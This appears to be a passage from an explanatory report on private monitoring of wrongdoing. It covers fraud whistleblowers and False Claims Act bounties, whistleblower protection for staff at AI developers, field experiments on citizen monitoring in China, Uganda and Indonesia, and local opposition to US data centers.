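The department's figures cannot show whether bounties bring out people who would otherwise have stayed silent. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) provides the best-known evidence on that. It examined shareholder lawsuits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, leaving out suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so some of these cases may have been serious mistakes rather than fraud.

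For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed it. The company itself did in 64 cases, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who did in the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
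| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The short sellers' share is partly guesswork, because they rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues credited them with a case whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke.

Shareholders had money at risk and the SEC had a legal duty to act, but together they exposed only a tenth of the frauds. Employees usually had neither, but they came across the evidence while doing their jobs, just as the customer finds a $2 charge on the bill. Journalists exposed 13% of the cases, or 24% when the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements it led to. A reporter gains more recognition for exposing a famous company than for exposing an accounting trick at an obscure one.

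In 82% of the cases in which the name of an employee who exposed a fraud became public, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. More than a third of the employees who exposed a fraud hid their identity. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried hard to make money from his information. He began to bet against the company's shares but stopped when he realized this broke insider-trading rules. A short seller paid him nothing, a newspaper refused to buy the story, the government would not hire him as a consultant, and a law firm gave him only a small contract.

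Where the government is a big customer, the False Claims Act can pay people who report fraud. In health care, the main example, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The three bounty cases in the sample that had settled paid whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after delays of up to ten years.

Dyck and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the gap in health care. Employees might speak up more in regulated industries generally, or health care companies might have fewer layers of management, which could let more staff see what executives do. Neither explained it. But employees exposed only 27 cases in the whole sample, so the health care figure must be based on a handful, and nobody assigned bounties to industries at random. The result is good evidence that large rewards bring informers forward, though the size of the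 effect is uncertain.

### Weak suits, delay and other objections

A chance at $6 million might tempt people to file baseless suits. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of shareholder suits that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million was lower in health care than elsewhere. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since they counted shareholders' suits, not relators'. In suits under the act, a lawyer who is paid only out of winnings also has little reason to take a hopeless case, and the government can ask the court to dismiss one.

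The public cost also looks small. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite an estimate by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis that federal agencies spent about $108.5 million on this litigation in 2018. Relators' suits produced $2.2 billion in settlements and judgments that year, about twenty times as much. The comparison leaves out what innocent companies spend defending themselves, which could be substantial.

Leder-Luis also asked whether the suits changed behavior, the fifth step in the monitoring chain. For four large, successful Medicare cases, he compared spending on the disputed care with spending on a blend of similar care that no relator had sued over. Spending fell by more than $18 billion over five years relative to that comparison, or on average 6.7 times what the companies paid in settlements. If that is right, most of the benefit came from false claims that companies stopped making. But four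 large, successful cases don't represent all suits, and many probably deter much less.

The act may also tempt an informer to wait, because a fraud that runs longer costs the government more and so earns her a larger bounty. Suppose the $10 million fraud will grow to $12 million in another year. Waiting would raise the billing manager's expected reward from $600,000 to $720,000, but under the first-to-file rule she will probably get nothing if a colleague sues first. She therefore gains by waiting only if the chance of that is below one in six. The rule should discourage waiting when a dozen people know about a fraud, but do little when only one does. The SEC's program addresses waiting more directly by cutting the reward of anyone who delays unreasonably.

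Companies complain that bounties encourage staff to go straight to the government instead of reporting internally first. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite a count by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, in which 113 of 126 relators had first raised the matter with a supervisor. Managers do not always act on such warnings. Wells Fargo received about 700 internal complaints about staff gaming its sales incentives years before the false-accounts scandal became widely known.

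Payment might also weaken people's moral motive to report fraud. In an experiment by the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, people were slightly less willing to report wrongdoing for $1,000 than for nothing, but more willing for $1 million. A small payment may make reporting look mercenary without making up for what the reporter stands to lose. A government that chooses a modest bounty as a safe compromise could therefore get fewer reports than if it offered nothing.

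### The constitutional challenge in *Zafirov*

Some judges doubt that Congress may give this power to private people. Clarissa Zafirov, a physician, sued her employer, Florida Medical Associates, and related companies for alleged Medicare fraud. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case and became the first federal judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, according to the National Law Review's *The Battle Continues*. She reasoned that a relator wields the power of an "officer of the United States", whom the Constitution requires the president to appoint, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov.

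On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously disagreed, reasoning that a relator, unlike an officer, does not hold a continuing position. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Holds That Qui Tam Provisions Of The False Claims Act*, the court found that the role lasts for one case, pays once and only if the case succeeds, and cannot pass to a successor. Four other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges.

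Zafirov's case now goes back to the trial court, which must decide whether the act violates two other parts of the Constitution. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Other challenges were pending in two more appeals courts in September 2026, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Supreme Court justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have also raised doubts about suits like Zafirov's.

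The act works because it lets private citizens sue for their own gain, and critics object to that. Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments On Whether The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions*, a commentary on the case, argues that relators mainly serve themselves and that the executive branch should decide whom to sue and when to settle. Defenders can reply that the executive can still end a relator's suit, as Brook Jackson discovered. But the easier it is for the government to do so, the less useful the act is against a company with friends in government, even though that control makes the act safer under the Constitution.

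### Staff of AI developers

Employees of AI developers are in a similar position to the billing manager. They may notice a skipped safety test or a misleading report long before any outsider. The laws written for them so far protect them from retaliation, but none pays a bounty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than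 $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made a report each month what they have done about it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Employees in other roles don't have these protections, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them when they report lawbreaking.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reach further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they would need only to act in good faith, not to prove that anyone broke the law. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights. The contract provision responds to restrictive severance and nondisclosure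 agreements, which *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says discourage AI staff from talking to the government. The bill has supporters in both parties, but LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025.

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. AI developers' staff can write to it in any official EU language and remain anonymous while answering follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of its AI Act. This is useful to people employed in the EU but offers much less to those working in the United States.

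The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, strengthened job protection for employees who report fraud at public companies but offered them no reward. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. Much of that fall may simply reflect the rise in auditors' share from 6% to 24% over the same period. If everyone else's share had shrunk in proportion, employees would have ended up at about 14.6%. Still, there is no sign in these figures that protection brought more employees forward. It is harder for a law to restore a lost promotion or the goodwill of future employers than to restore a job.

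A bounty like the False Claims Act's would be hard to apply to AI risks, because it is a percentage of the money recovered, and the government has nothing to recover when a risk has not yet caused a loss. If an employee reveals that a developer released a dangerous model without testing it, and nothing has gone wrong, a 20% share of the loss would be zero. A state could instead pay a percentage of the fine. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. With a 10% chance of success, the expected payment would be at most $30,000. An AI researcher may hold company stock worth far more than that, and a damaging report could reduce its value.

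A government could also pay informers from a fund. The US program for reports of money laundering works this way, but Congress set aside no money for it when it passed the law. Officials would also have to put a price on a disaster that had not happened and might never happen.

Contracts offer a partial way around the problem. The Justice Department already uses the False Claims Act against contractors who knowingly break cybersecurity requirements, according to its *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. In such cases, the government can argue that it paid for security it did not get, even if no hacker broke in. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about its safety tests, an employee might bring a similar claim. The SEC's program could also reward a report that a developer had deceived its investors, provided the penalties exceeded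 $1 million. Neither the Act nor the SEC's program would cover a danger that the developer had not lied about.

All of these rules depend on people inside the company seeing what it does. If AI developers automate more of their staff's work, fewer people will see it. Suppose each person who knows about a serious problem has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 do.

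## Two field experiments: pollution complaints in China and clinic monitoring in Uganda

The Athenian speeches and the False Claims Act's totals don't show how much abuse there would have been without private accusers. Researchers can answer that kind of question with a field experiment, in which they randomly choose which factories, clinics or villages get extra monitoring and compare them with a control group. They have used this method in China, Uganda and Indonesia to test monitoring by ordinary people who weren't offered a bounty. Pollution violations fell by more than half in one experiment, but in another the people who were supposed to monitor did little monitoring.

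### Complaints about Chinese factories

China's environment ministry makes the largest industrial polluters install meters on their chimneys and waste pipes. By January 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Provincial websites publish the readings hourly alongside the legal limits, so anyone can see which plants exceed them. Yet more than 33% of the plants broke a limit in 2019.

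Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, attribute this to pressures on the local environmental bureaus that enforce the limits. Bureau staff told them that local politicians wanted growth and jobs, which usually meant going easy on important firms. But the politicians and the bureaus also feared protests, which could end an official's career. A bureau therefore had reason to ignore a violation that nobody seemed to mind and to act on one that might lead to protests. Complying was not technically difficult. When the researchers joined a few inspections, they found that almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy.

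In this setting, the meters serve as a police patrol, and a complaint is a fire alarm about pollution they have already detected. The bureau learns nothing new about the pollution from a complaint, only that somebody is unhappy about it.

The experiment ran from May to December 2020. Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned every plant to one of three groups. They did nothing about violations in the control group, which contained about a seventh of the plants. When a plant in another seventh broke a limit, a volunteer wrote a public post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local bureau's official account. When a plant in the other five-sevenths did so, a volunteer complained privately, by sending the bureau a direct message, filling in a form on the government's complaints website, calling its hotline or telephoning the company. The public and private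 complaints had essentially the same wording.

Each day, a computer program listed the plants that had exceeded a limit in the previous 24 hours. Graduate students, who did not know which group a plant belonged to, then removed false readings, such as those from a plant that had stopped production. About 15 volunteers a day filed the complaints, with no more than one complaint per plant each week. They filed 2,941 complaints over the eight months.

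In the control group, the average plant broke a limit on 0.94% of days, or about three and a half days a year. Private complaints cut that rate by about a quarter, and public posts cut it by 62%, to about 1.3 days a year. The public posts also lowered the average concentration of sulfur dioxide in the plants' air emissions by 12.2%, and of chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. The effects of private complaints on these concentrations were too small to distinguish from zero.

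Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. After public posts, plants spent fewer days far above the limit and more days below 40% of it, but the number of days just under it did not rise. This pattern fits managers having simply switched the equipment back on.

### Why the public posts worked better

To test whether publicity made the difference, Buntaine and colleagues paid a social media company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the public posts. The other posts got fewer than one on average, and environmental groups' posts about pollution usually got a third or a quarter as many as the promoted posts. Bureaus replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the extra likes and shares raised that by about six percentage points. Replies to promoted posts were also twice as long, and the chance that a reply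 documented a site inspection rose by more than 60%.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The posts did not prompt more citizens to complain, and suspicious meter readings, which might indicate tampering, did not increase. In some of the private messages, volunteers threatened to go to higher officials, but this made no measurable difference to the bureaus' response. Bureau chiefs in the last three years of their five-year terms, with a possible promotion approaching, were more responsive to public posts than chiefs who had just started. These results are consistent with the researchers' view that officials were worried about unrest.

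A single complaint seems to have been enough, as the volunteer's dilemma assumes. Among violations of similar severity, those that drew several private complaints led to no more improvement than those that drew one. (This comparison was not part of the random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.)

A bureau with few inspectors might respond to complaints about one plant by neglecting another. To check, the researchers put 95% of the plants in some cities into the complaint groups and only 70% in others. If complaints merely drew inspectors away from other plants, the control plants should have polluted more in the 95% cities, but their pollution did not differ significantly between the two sets of cities. Sulfur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities, though that estimate is imprecise. Every city had many plants in the complaint groups, so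 the comparison cannot show what happens when a city goes from no complaints to some.

Filing a complaint was also quick, taking a volunteer less than five minutes on average. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that posting about every violation in China would cost about 170,000 yuan in labor and would cut emissions worth at least 360 million yuan a year at official pollution charges. That benefit is far larger than the labor cost, but they had no data on what firms would spend to comply, and somebody would also have to find and check the violations.

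### Who would complain without being asked

These complaints work well and take five minutes to file, a much smaller burden than the $500 that keeps the $2 customers silent. It still took an experiment to get them filed, because someone first has to look up the readings, know which ones are false alarms, and care about a chimney that may be hundreds of miles away.

The researchers found and verified the violations for the volunteers, wrote their scripts and gave them a list of plants each day. The volunteers came through three environmental organizations and complained about whichever plants were on the list, whether or not those plants had harmed them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that officials respond to complaints, but not that citizens would make them unprompted. Buntaine and colleagues leave the question of how to get more people to take part spontaneously to future research.

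During those eight months, people filed 271,859 pollution complaints with the government on their own, but only 5,478, or 2%, were explicitly about violations by the monitored plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes. This is what one would expect from self-interested monitors, since a smell is harder to ignore than an emissions website. But a smell is also hard to trace. The internal rules of two bureaus that the researchers visited required staff to address every complaint unless it was inaccurate or they could not link it to a particular source, and they often could not link complaints about smells to one. The people who could name the polluter mostly had no grievance of their own.

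The volunteers also did not reveal that anyone had organized them. A bureau that took each post as a spontaneous sign of local anger may have overestimated the risk of a protest. If campaign groups or a plant's competitors produced such posts in bulk, with purchased likes, bureaus might learn to discount them. Bureaus were not yet doing so by the end of the experiment, when the effects were larger than at the start, but the experiment lasted only eight months.

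### Village meetings about Ugandan clinics

Families who depend on a bad clinic have much more at stake than most visitors to a Chinese emissions website. In the mid-2000s, about half the staff of Uganda's rural public clinics were absent on a typical day, and patients waited more than two hours. Several government departments were supposed to supervise the clinics but rarely did.

Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, tested whether patients could supervise their clinics. They randomly chose half of 50 clinics for a program of meetings run by local organizations. J-PAL, a research center that specializes in field experiments, summarizes the steps in *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. Residents met to discuss their clinic and how they might monitor it, and the staff met separately to discuss the clinic's problems. The two groups then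 met to agree on a plan, and met again six months later to review it. At the meetings, the organizers handed out a report card that compared the clinic with others and with national standards, and listed what patients were entitled to.

Around the clinics in the program, 97 children per 1,000 live births died before the age of five, compared with 144 around the other clinics, a difference of 33%. Staff absence was 13 percentage points lower than the 47% rate at the comparison clinics, and patients waited 12 minutes less. Björkman and Svensson also found that residents had become more involved in monitoring the staff. Four years after the program began, child mortality was still 23% lower. Katherine Donato and Adrian Garcia Mosqueira reproduced the original results when they reanalyzed the data for 3ie, a nonprofit that promotes the evaluation of development programs.

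The report cards mattered. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) tested a cheaper version of the program that kept the meetings but left out the information on staff performance. About half of 25 other clinics were randomly chosen to get this version, and the study found no effect on the quality of care or on health. Residents with a report card mostly chose problems that staff or patients could fix, such as absence and opening hours, while residents without one mostly listed problems that only somebody else could solve, such as a lack of money or late deliveries of medicine.

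Residents can therefore know that a clinic is bad without knowing whom to blame, and finding out is expensive. J-PAL puts the cost of the full program at about $10,000 per community over four years, mainly for collecting the report card data. No resident would have paid that for a share in a better clinic. The program also worked less well, at least at first, in communities with more ethnic divisions or more unequal incomes. Residents there were less likely to monitor the staff, perhaps because they found it harder to act together.

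### A larger trial with weaker results

A decade later, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson tested a program that they had modeled as closely as possible on the first one. Their study, *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (2026), covered 187 Ugandan health centers and 7,288 nearby households, and again used random assignment. The program included report cards, separate meetings for residents and staff, a joint meeting to write a "social contract", and a return visit every six months. On average, about 100 residents came to each community meeting.

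Raffler and colleagues point out that a program like this could improve health in three ways, and that most people have only one of them in mind:

- Citizen pressure: residents learn how their clinic compares with others, watch the staff more closely and complain or shame them into working harder.
- Use: residents go to the clinic more often instead of treating themselves or visiting a traditional healer. Their health can improve even if the staff behave exactly as before.
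- A direct effect on staff: health workers learn that their clinic is doing badly, or feel that somebody is watching, and make more effort even if no resident ever complains.

The researchers measured each of these separately. They asked residents whether they had discussed the clinic at village meetings and whether the community would find out if a health worker didn't turn up. They asked the staff similar questions, and also whether any resident had reported a health worker in the past year. They also visited the clinics unannounced.

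Twenty months after the program began, the researchers found no increase in citizen pressure. Only two of their seven measures of it had changed significantly, and both had fallen. Residents did not use the clinics more, and on average their health was no better and no fewer children died.

Treatment did improve a little. Patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that somebody had clearly explained their diagnosis and 1.5 points more likely to have had privacy during the examination. Clinics were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs. The drug result may be the most valuable, because staff at many clinics were stealing medicine to sell privately, and 88% of households thought this was an important reason for poor care. Shortages may have fallen because staff stole less, or just because they sent in their orders on time. Without the drug result, the overall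 improvement in treatment is no longer statistically significant.

Since residents were not applying any more pressure, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the program affected the staff directly. Treatment improved nearly twice as much where local health officials came to the meetings. Unlike the residents, these officials could discipline health workers. But their attendance was not random, and they may have preferred to visit clinics that were already improving.

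### Why the residents did not press harder

Low reach can't easily explain why this program didn't work when Björkman and Svensson's did. Fewer than 20% of households in the program's villages had heard of the meetings, but in Björkman and Svensson's trial, the people at an average meeting came from only about 6% of local households. A hundred people should also be plenty if monitoring needs only one or two determined ones.

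Residents were not especially fatalistic, either. Before the program, about a third of household heads said they had at least some power to improve care at their clinic, and 81% agreed that people like them had a say in it. The program did no better where the ruling party was weak than where it was strong, which suggests that residents were not held back by fear of seeming to oppose the government. Such fear was plausible because Uganda's president has been in power since 1986 and tolerates little opposition.

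Raffler and colleagues give more weight to two other obstacles. One is that residents could not easily tell who was at fault for the problems. Suppose a mother takes a sick child to the clinic and finds that there is no medicine. The nurse may have sold it or forgotten to order it, or the national store may never have sent it. The nurse will blame the store, which everyone knows is unreliable. The mother can't tell who is at fault from a report card showing that the clinic is worse than average.

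The other obstacle is that residents had no way to punish staff, such as by firing a nurse or cutting her pay. If watching the staff leads to nothing, a sensible person will stop doing it, however much she cares about the clinic. Even if a better clinic is worth $50 to her, a complaint with a 2% chance of success justifies only a dollar's worth of effort.

### Did the first program work because conditions were worse?

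Raffler and colleagues also suggest that the earlier trial did so much better because child mortality was higher at the time. In 2004, 117 of every 1,000 children born in Uganda died before the age of five. By 2014, 59 did. Simple changes, such as taking a sick child to a clinic, may save many lives when conditions are terrible but far fewer once most families have already made them. The table shows their comparison of six similar programs, in order of child mortality when each began.

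| Program | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure? | More use of clinics? | Better treatment? | Fewer child deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
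| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The Indian entries are unclear because Raffler and colleagues describe that program's results differently in their text and in their table.

Their own data fit the pattern, since significantly fewer children died and residents used the clinics more in the areas where child mortality had been highest before the program. So the average result doesn't show that such programs are useless, particularly in very poor places. But six programs in five countries differ in many ways besides child mortality, and results for part of a sample are more likely to be due to chance. The first Ugandan trial covered only 50 clinics, so chance may also have exaggerated its effect.

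The pattern is less encouraging for citizen monitoring than for public health. Residents put more pressure on staff in only one of the five programs that reported on this. In the poorest places, the benefits seem to have come mainly from getting more people to the clinic, which doesn't require residents to monitor staff.

### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

None of these trials compared citizens with official inspectors. Olken (2007) made that comparison in *Monitoring Corruption*, using 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road under a government program that gave a typical village about $8,800. A team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers, so its members could, for instance, bill for rock that never arrived, or ask their neighbors to work unpaid for the good of the village and then claim the wages.

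To estimate the theft, Olken sent engineers after the roads were finished. They dug holes at random points to measure the layers of sand, rock and gravel, checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows away, so he also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals. On average, about 24% of reported spending was unaccounted for.

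Normally a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken told a random group of villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. This cut missing spending from around 28% to around 20%. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop, because villages that auditors visited only after construction did as well as those they also visited during it.

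Even with audits, a fifth of the money for the village road projects went missing. One explanation is that the auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or an improper tender, which is suspicious but does not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The audits worked best where the village head had to stand for reelection within two years, so voters may have provided some of the punishment that the courts did not. Some officials may also have switched to favors that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

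In about two-thirds of the same 608 villages, chosen in a separate random draw, Olken also tried to get more residents to take part. Many villages therefore had both a guaranteed audit and the extra participation. The road-building team already had to account for its spending at three public meetings. But Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decided whom to invite. Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. In some villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and somebody read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

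Attendance at the meetings rose by about 40%, and where there were comment forms, about 140 people filled one in before each meeting. But this had little effect on theft. Corruption came up at slightly more meetings, but serious action, such as demanding the money back or replacing a supplier, remained very rare. Total missing spending fell by at most three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

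The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up a much larger part of the budget. Olken attributes this to villagers guarding their own pay and leaving others to guard the materials. If the team stole $1,000 worth of rock in a village of 2,500 adults, recovering it would be worth 40 cents to each adult, whereas a laborer who found that the team had pocketed ten days of his wages could ask for all ten days' pay at the meeting.

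Stolen wages may also have been easier to notice than missing rock. Olken doubts this, because villagers' suspicions of corruption matched overcharging for materials but not missing wages. The invitations also reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and so couldn't attend the meetings. He regards this evidence as suggestive, since he did not control where the workers came from. Still, it is the most direct sign in these experiments that people monitor out of self-interest and stop when they have no personal stake.

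The comment forms reduced theft only when schools sent them home with the children. Olken suspects that when neighborhood heads handed them out, many went to the village leaders' supporters. Something similar is likely wherever officials can choose their own monitors.

### What made the difference

The Chinese and Ugandan experiments tested different questions. In China, researchers made sure that complaints arrived and measured how officials and plants responded. In Uganda, they gave residents information and a place to meet, then observed whether residents acted. The Chinese results therefore cover the last two steps of the monitoring chain, and the Ugandan results mostly cover the third. Nobody knows how Ugandan health officials would have responded to 2,941 documented complaints about absent nurses, or how many Chinese citizens would have posted on Weibo after one village meeting.

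Some of the contrast is still informative, because responsibility was easier to establish in China than in Uganda. A meter reading above the legal limit identifies both the violation and the plant, and neither the plant nor the bureau can easily dispute it. An empty medicine cabinet in a Ugandan clinic could be the fault of several parties. The Indonesian case was somewhere in between, since a laborer knows whether he got paid, but an engineer has to dig into a road to show that it is too thin.

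Publicity helped in China and probably in Indonesia, where auditors read their findings aloud to the officials' neighbors. But the Ugandan report cards were public too, and residents discussed them face to face with the staff. Publicity seems to work when it reaches someone who has both something to lose and the power to act. A Chinese bureau chief worried about protests had both. A Ugandan nurse might feel embarrassed, but she kept her job and couldn't have fixed the national drug supply.

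That makes official power hard to replace. In the 2007 working-paper version of *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson concluded that community monitoring can improve services where supervision from above is ineffective. Their first trial remains the best evidence for this. But in the other experiments, the clearest gains came where someone with authority was involved: a bureau that could send inspectors, an auditor who was certain to come, or perhaps a health official attending a village meeting.

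## Residents against data centers in the United States

Residents of a US town have more power over a data center (a building full of computers that runs online services and AI models) than Ugandan villagers had over a nurse, whom they could complain about but not dismiss. Residents can object at a zoning hearing, vote out the officials who approve the project and, in many places, petition for a ban and pass it themselves. Nobody had to recruit these residents, whereas researchers recruited the volunteers in China. By the end of March 2026, 833 groups in 49 states were opposing data centers, according to Data Center Watch (2026), a project that tracks such groups.

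### Why neighbors act

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had mostly local concerns, such as noise, water use, property values, green space and utility bills. If noise from the cooling equipment lowered the value of a $300,000 house by 5%, the owner would lose $15,000, which is enough to justify spending many evenings at council meetings. People with this concentrated stake can easily find one another because they live near the same site.

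Higher electricity bills affect people over a wider area. In Ohio, data centers are raising energy costs across the state, and some residents told a local reporter that they were already making tough choices about what to cut (WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026)). A town that bans data centers protects its peace and quiet, but its residents may save little on electricity if the developer builds in the next county.

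A proposed site also gives people with different politics a single thing to oppose. Fortune (2026) reported that at a packed meeting in Murdock, Nebraska, population about 275, conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, opposed a proposed data center, while labor leaders supported it. The neighbors agreed without a published rule to guide them, although Weingast thought such agreement was hard to reach.

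Unlike a lawsuit, a petition for a ban doesn't require residents to prove a loss, and a few of them can start the process. In Trenton, Ohio, which has about 8,200 registered voters, a petition to ban large data centers had 336 valid signatures. The city council declined to put the ban on the November ballot, but the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to hold the vote (Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026)).

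Secrecy is the main obstacle in an otherwise favorable setting for public monitoring. Developers often have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn of a project very late. Residents can easily notice construction, but by then the developer usually holds permits that a later vote cannot revoke.

### From $64 billion to 41 ballot measures

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a security company that also sells risk analysis to AI companies. Its author, Miquel Vila, told WIRED (2025) that no client pays for the project. Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Its next report, *Q2 2025 UPDATE* (2025), added $98 billion for April through June 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) report put the figure for that quarter at about $130 billion, across at least 75 projects.

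These totals include both canceled and delayed projects. Of the first $64 billion, opponents had blocked $18 billion and delayed the rest. Vila relied on public documents such as news stories, legal filings and social media posts, and acknowledges that the rise has other possible explanations. Companies were building far more data centers, which gave more communities something to oppose, and growing press coverage may have encouraged them. Growth was also uneven. The project's total for 2025 was between $152 billion and $156 billion, so if $98 billion of that came in one quarter, the other three quarters contributed less than $60 billion.

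In April 2026, opponents won a referendum in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where voters approved restrictions on future data centers by about two to one. In *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) described the vote as the first of its kind.

Published counts of the measures on the November 3 ballot range from 41 to 47, probably because trackers disagree about what qualifies. The lowest count, from the election-cataloging nonprofit Ballotpedia, covers only local measures. Ballotpedia reported that voters favored limits in 40 of the 41 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), and a legal review in the National Law Review (2026) gives the same figures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, they presumably rejected something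 a developer wanted. For instance, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres beside a proposed data center campus.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The opposition was bipartisan. In a larger set of 45 measures, median support for limits was about 77% both in counties that Donald Trump won in 2024 and in those that Kamala Harris won (Nieboer, 2026, *Election Aftershocks*).

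The industry did better in Clarksville, Arkansas, where about 65% of the roughly 1,000 people who voted on December 1 backed bonds for a $6.6 billion data center. Opponents had forced the vote after the city council approved up to $55 billion in bonds, which the developer, Serverfarm, has to repay, and a 65% cut in the data center's property tax for 30 years (Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026)). Debra Hobbs, one of the opposition's organizers, thinks the company won people over by spending locally, including a $150,000 donation to the school district. She also says that many residents had not heard of the project until construction began, despite several public meetings. Another vote is due in North Dakota on December 15.

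### Piqua: a ban and three recalls

In November 2025 the city commission of Piqua, in southwest Ohio, approved a $1 billion data center for Meta on 600 acres of city land. The commission used an emergency vote to skip the usual three readings. Paul Simmons, a commissioner who voted against the project, later said that residents who came to speak had been "ignored, made fun of, treated horribly" (WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026)). One voter told a reporter it felt as if the city had approved the project "sneakily" (WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026)).

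A year later, 67% of voters approved a charter amendment that bans data centers drawing more than 25 megawatts at their peak. Limits of about this size allow ordinary data centers but exclude the huge campuses that companies now build for AI. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, an analysis by the energy-project tracking firm Cleanview, puts Meta's campus at 1,400 megawatts, 56 times the limit.

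In a separate election on the same day, more than 70% of voters chose to remove the mayor, the vice mayor and a third commissioner. Turnout was about 36%. The mayor, James Vetter, had called the project "the best economic development Piqua has seen in 40 years" (WHIO-TV's *ELECTION 2026* (2026)).

Within a year, Piqua's residents had punished the officials responsible, but they may not have stopped the data center. The city said after the vote that it was unclear whether the amendment would affect Meta's project, which was already underway. In February 2027, residents will vote on another amendment to the same section of the charter.

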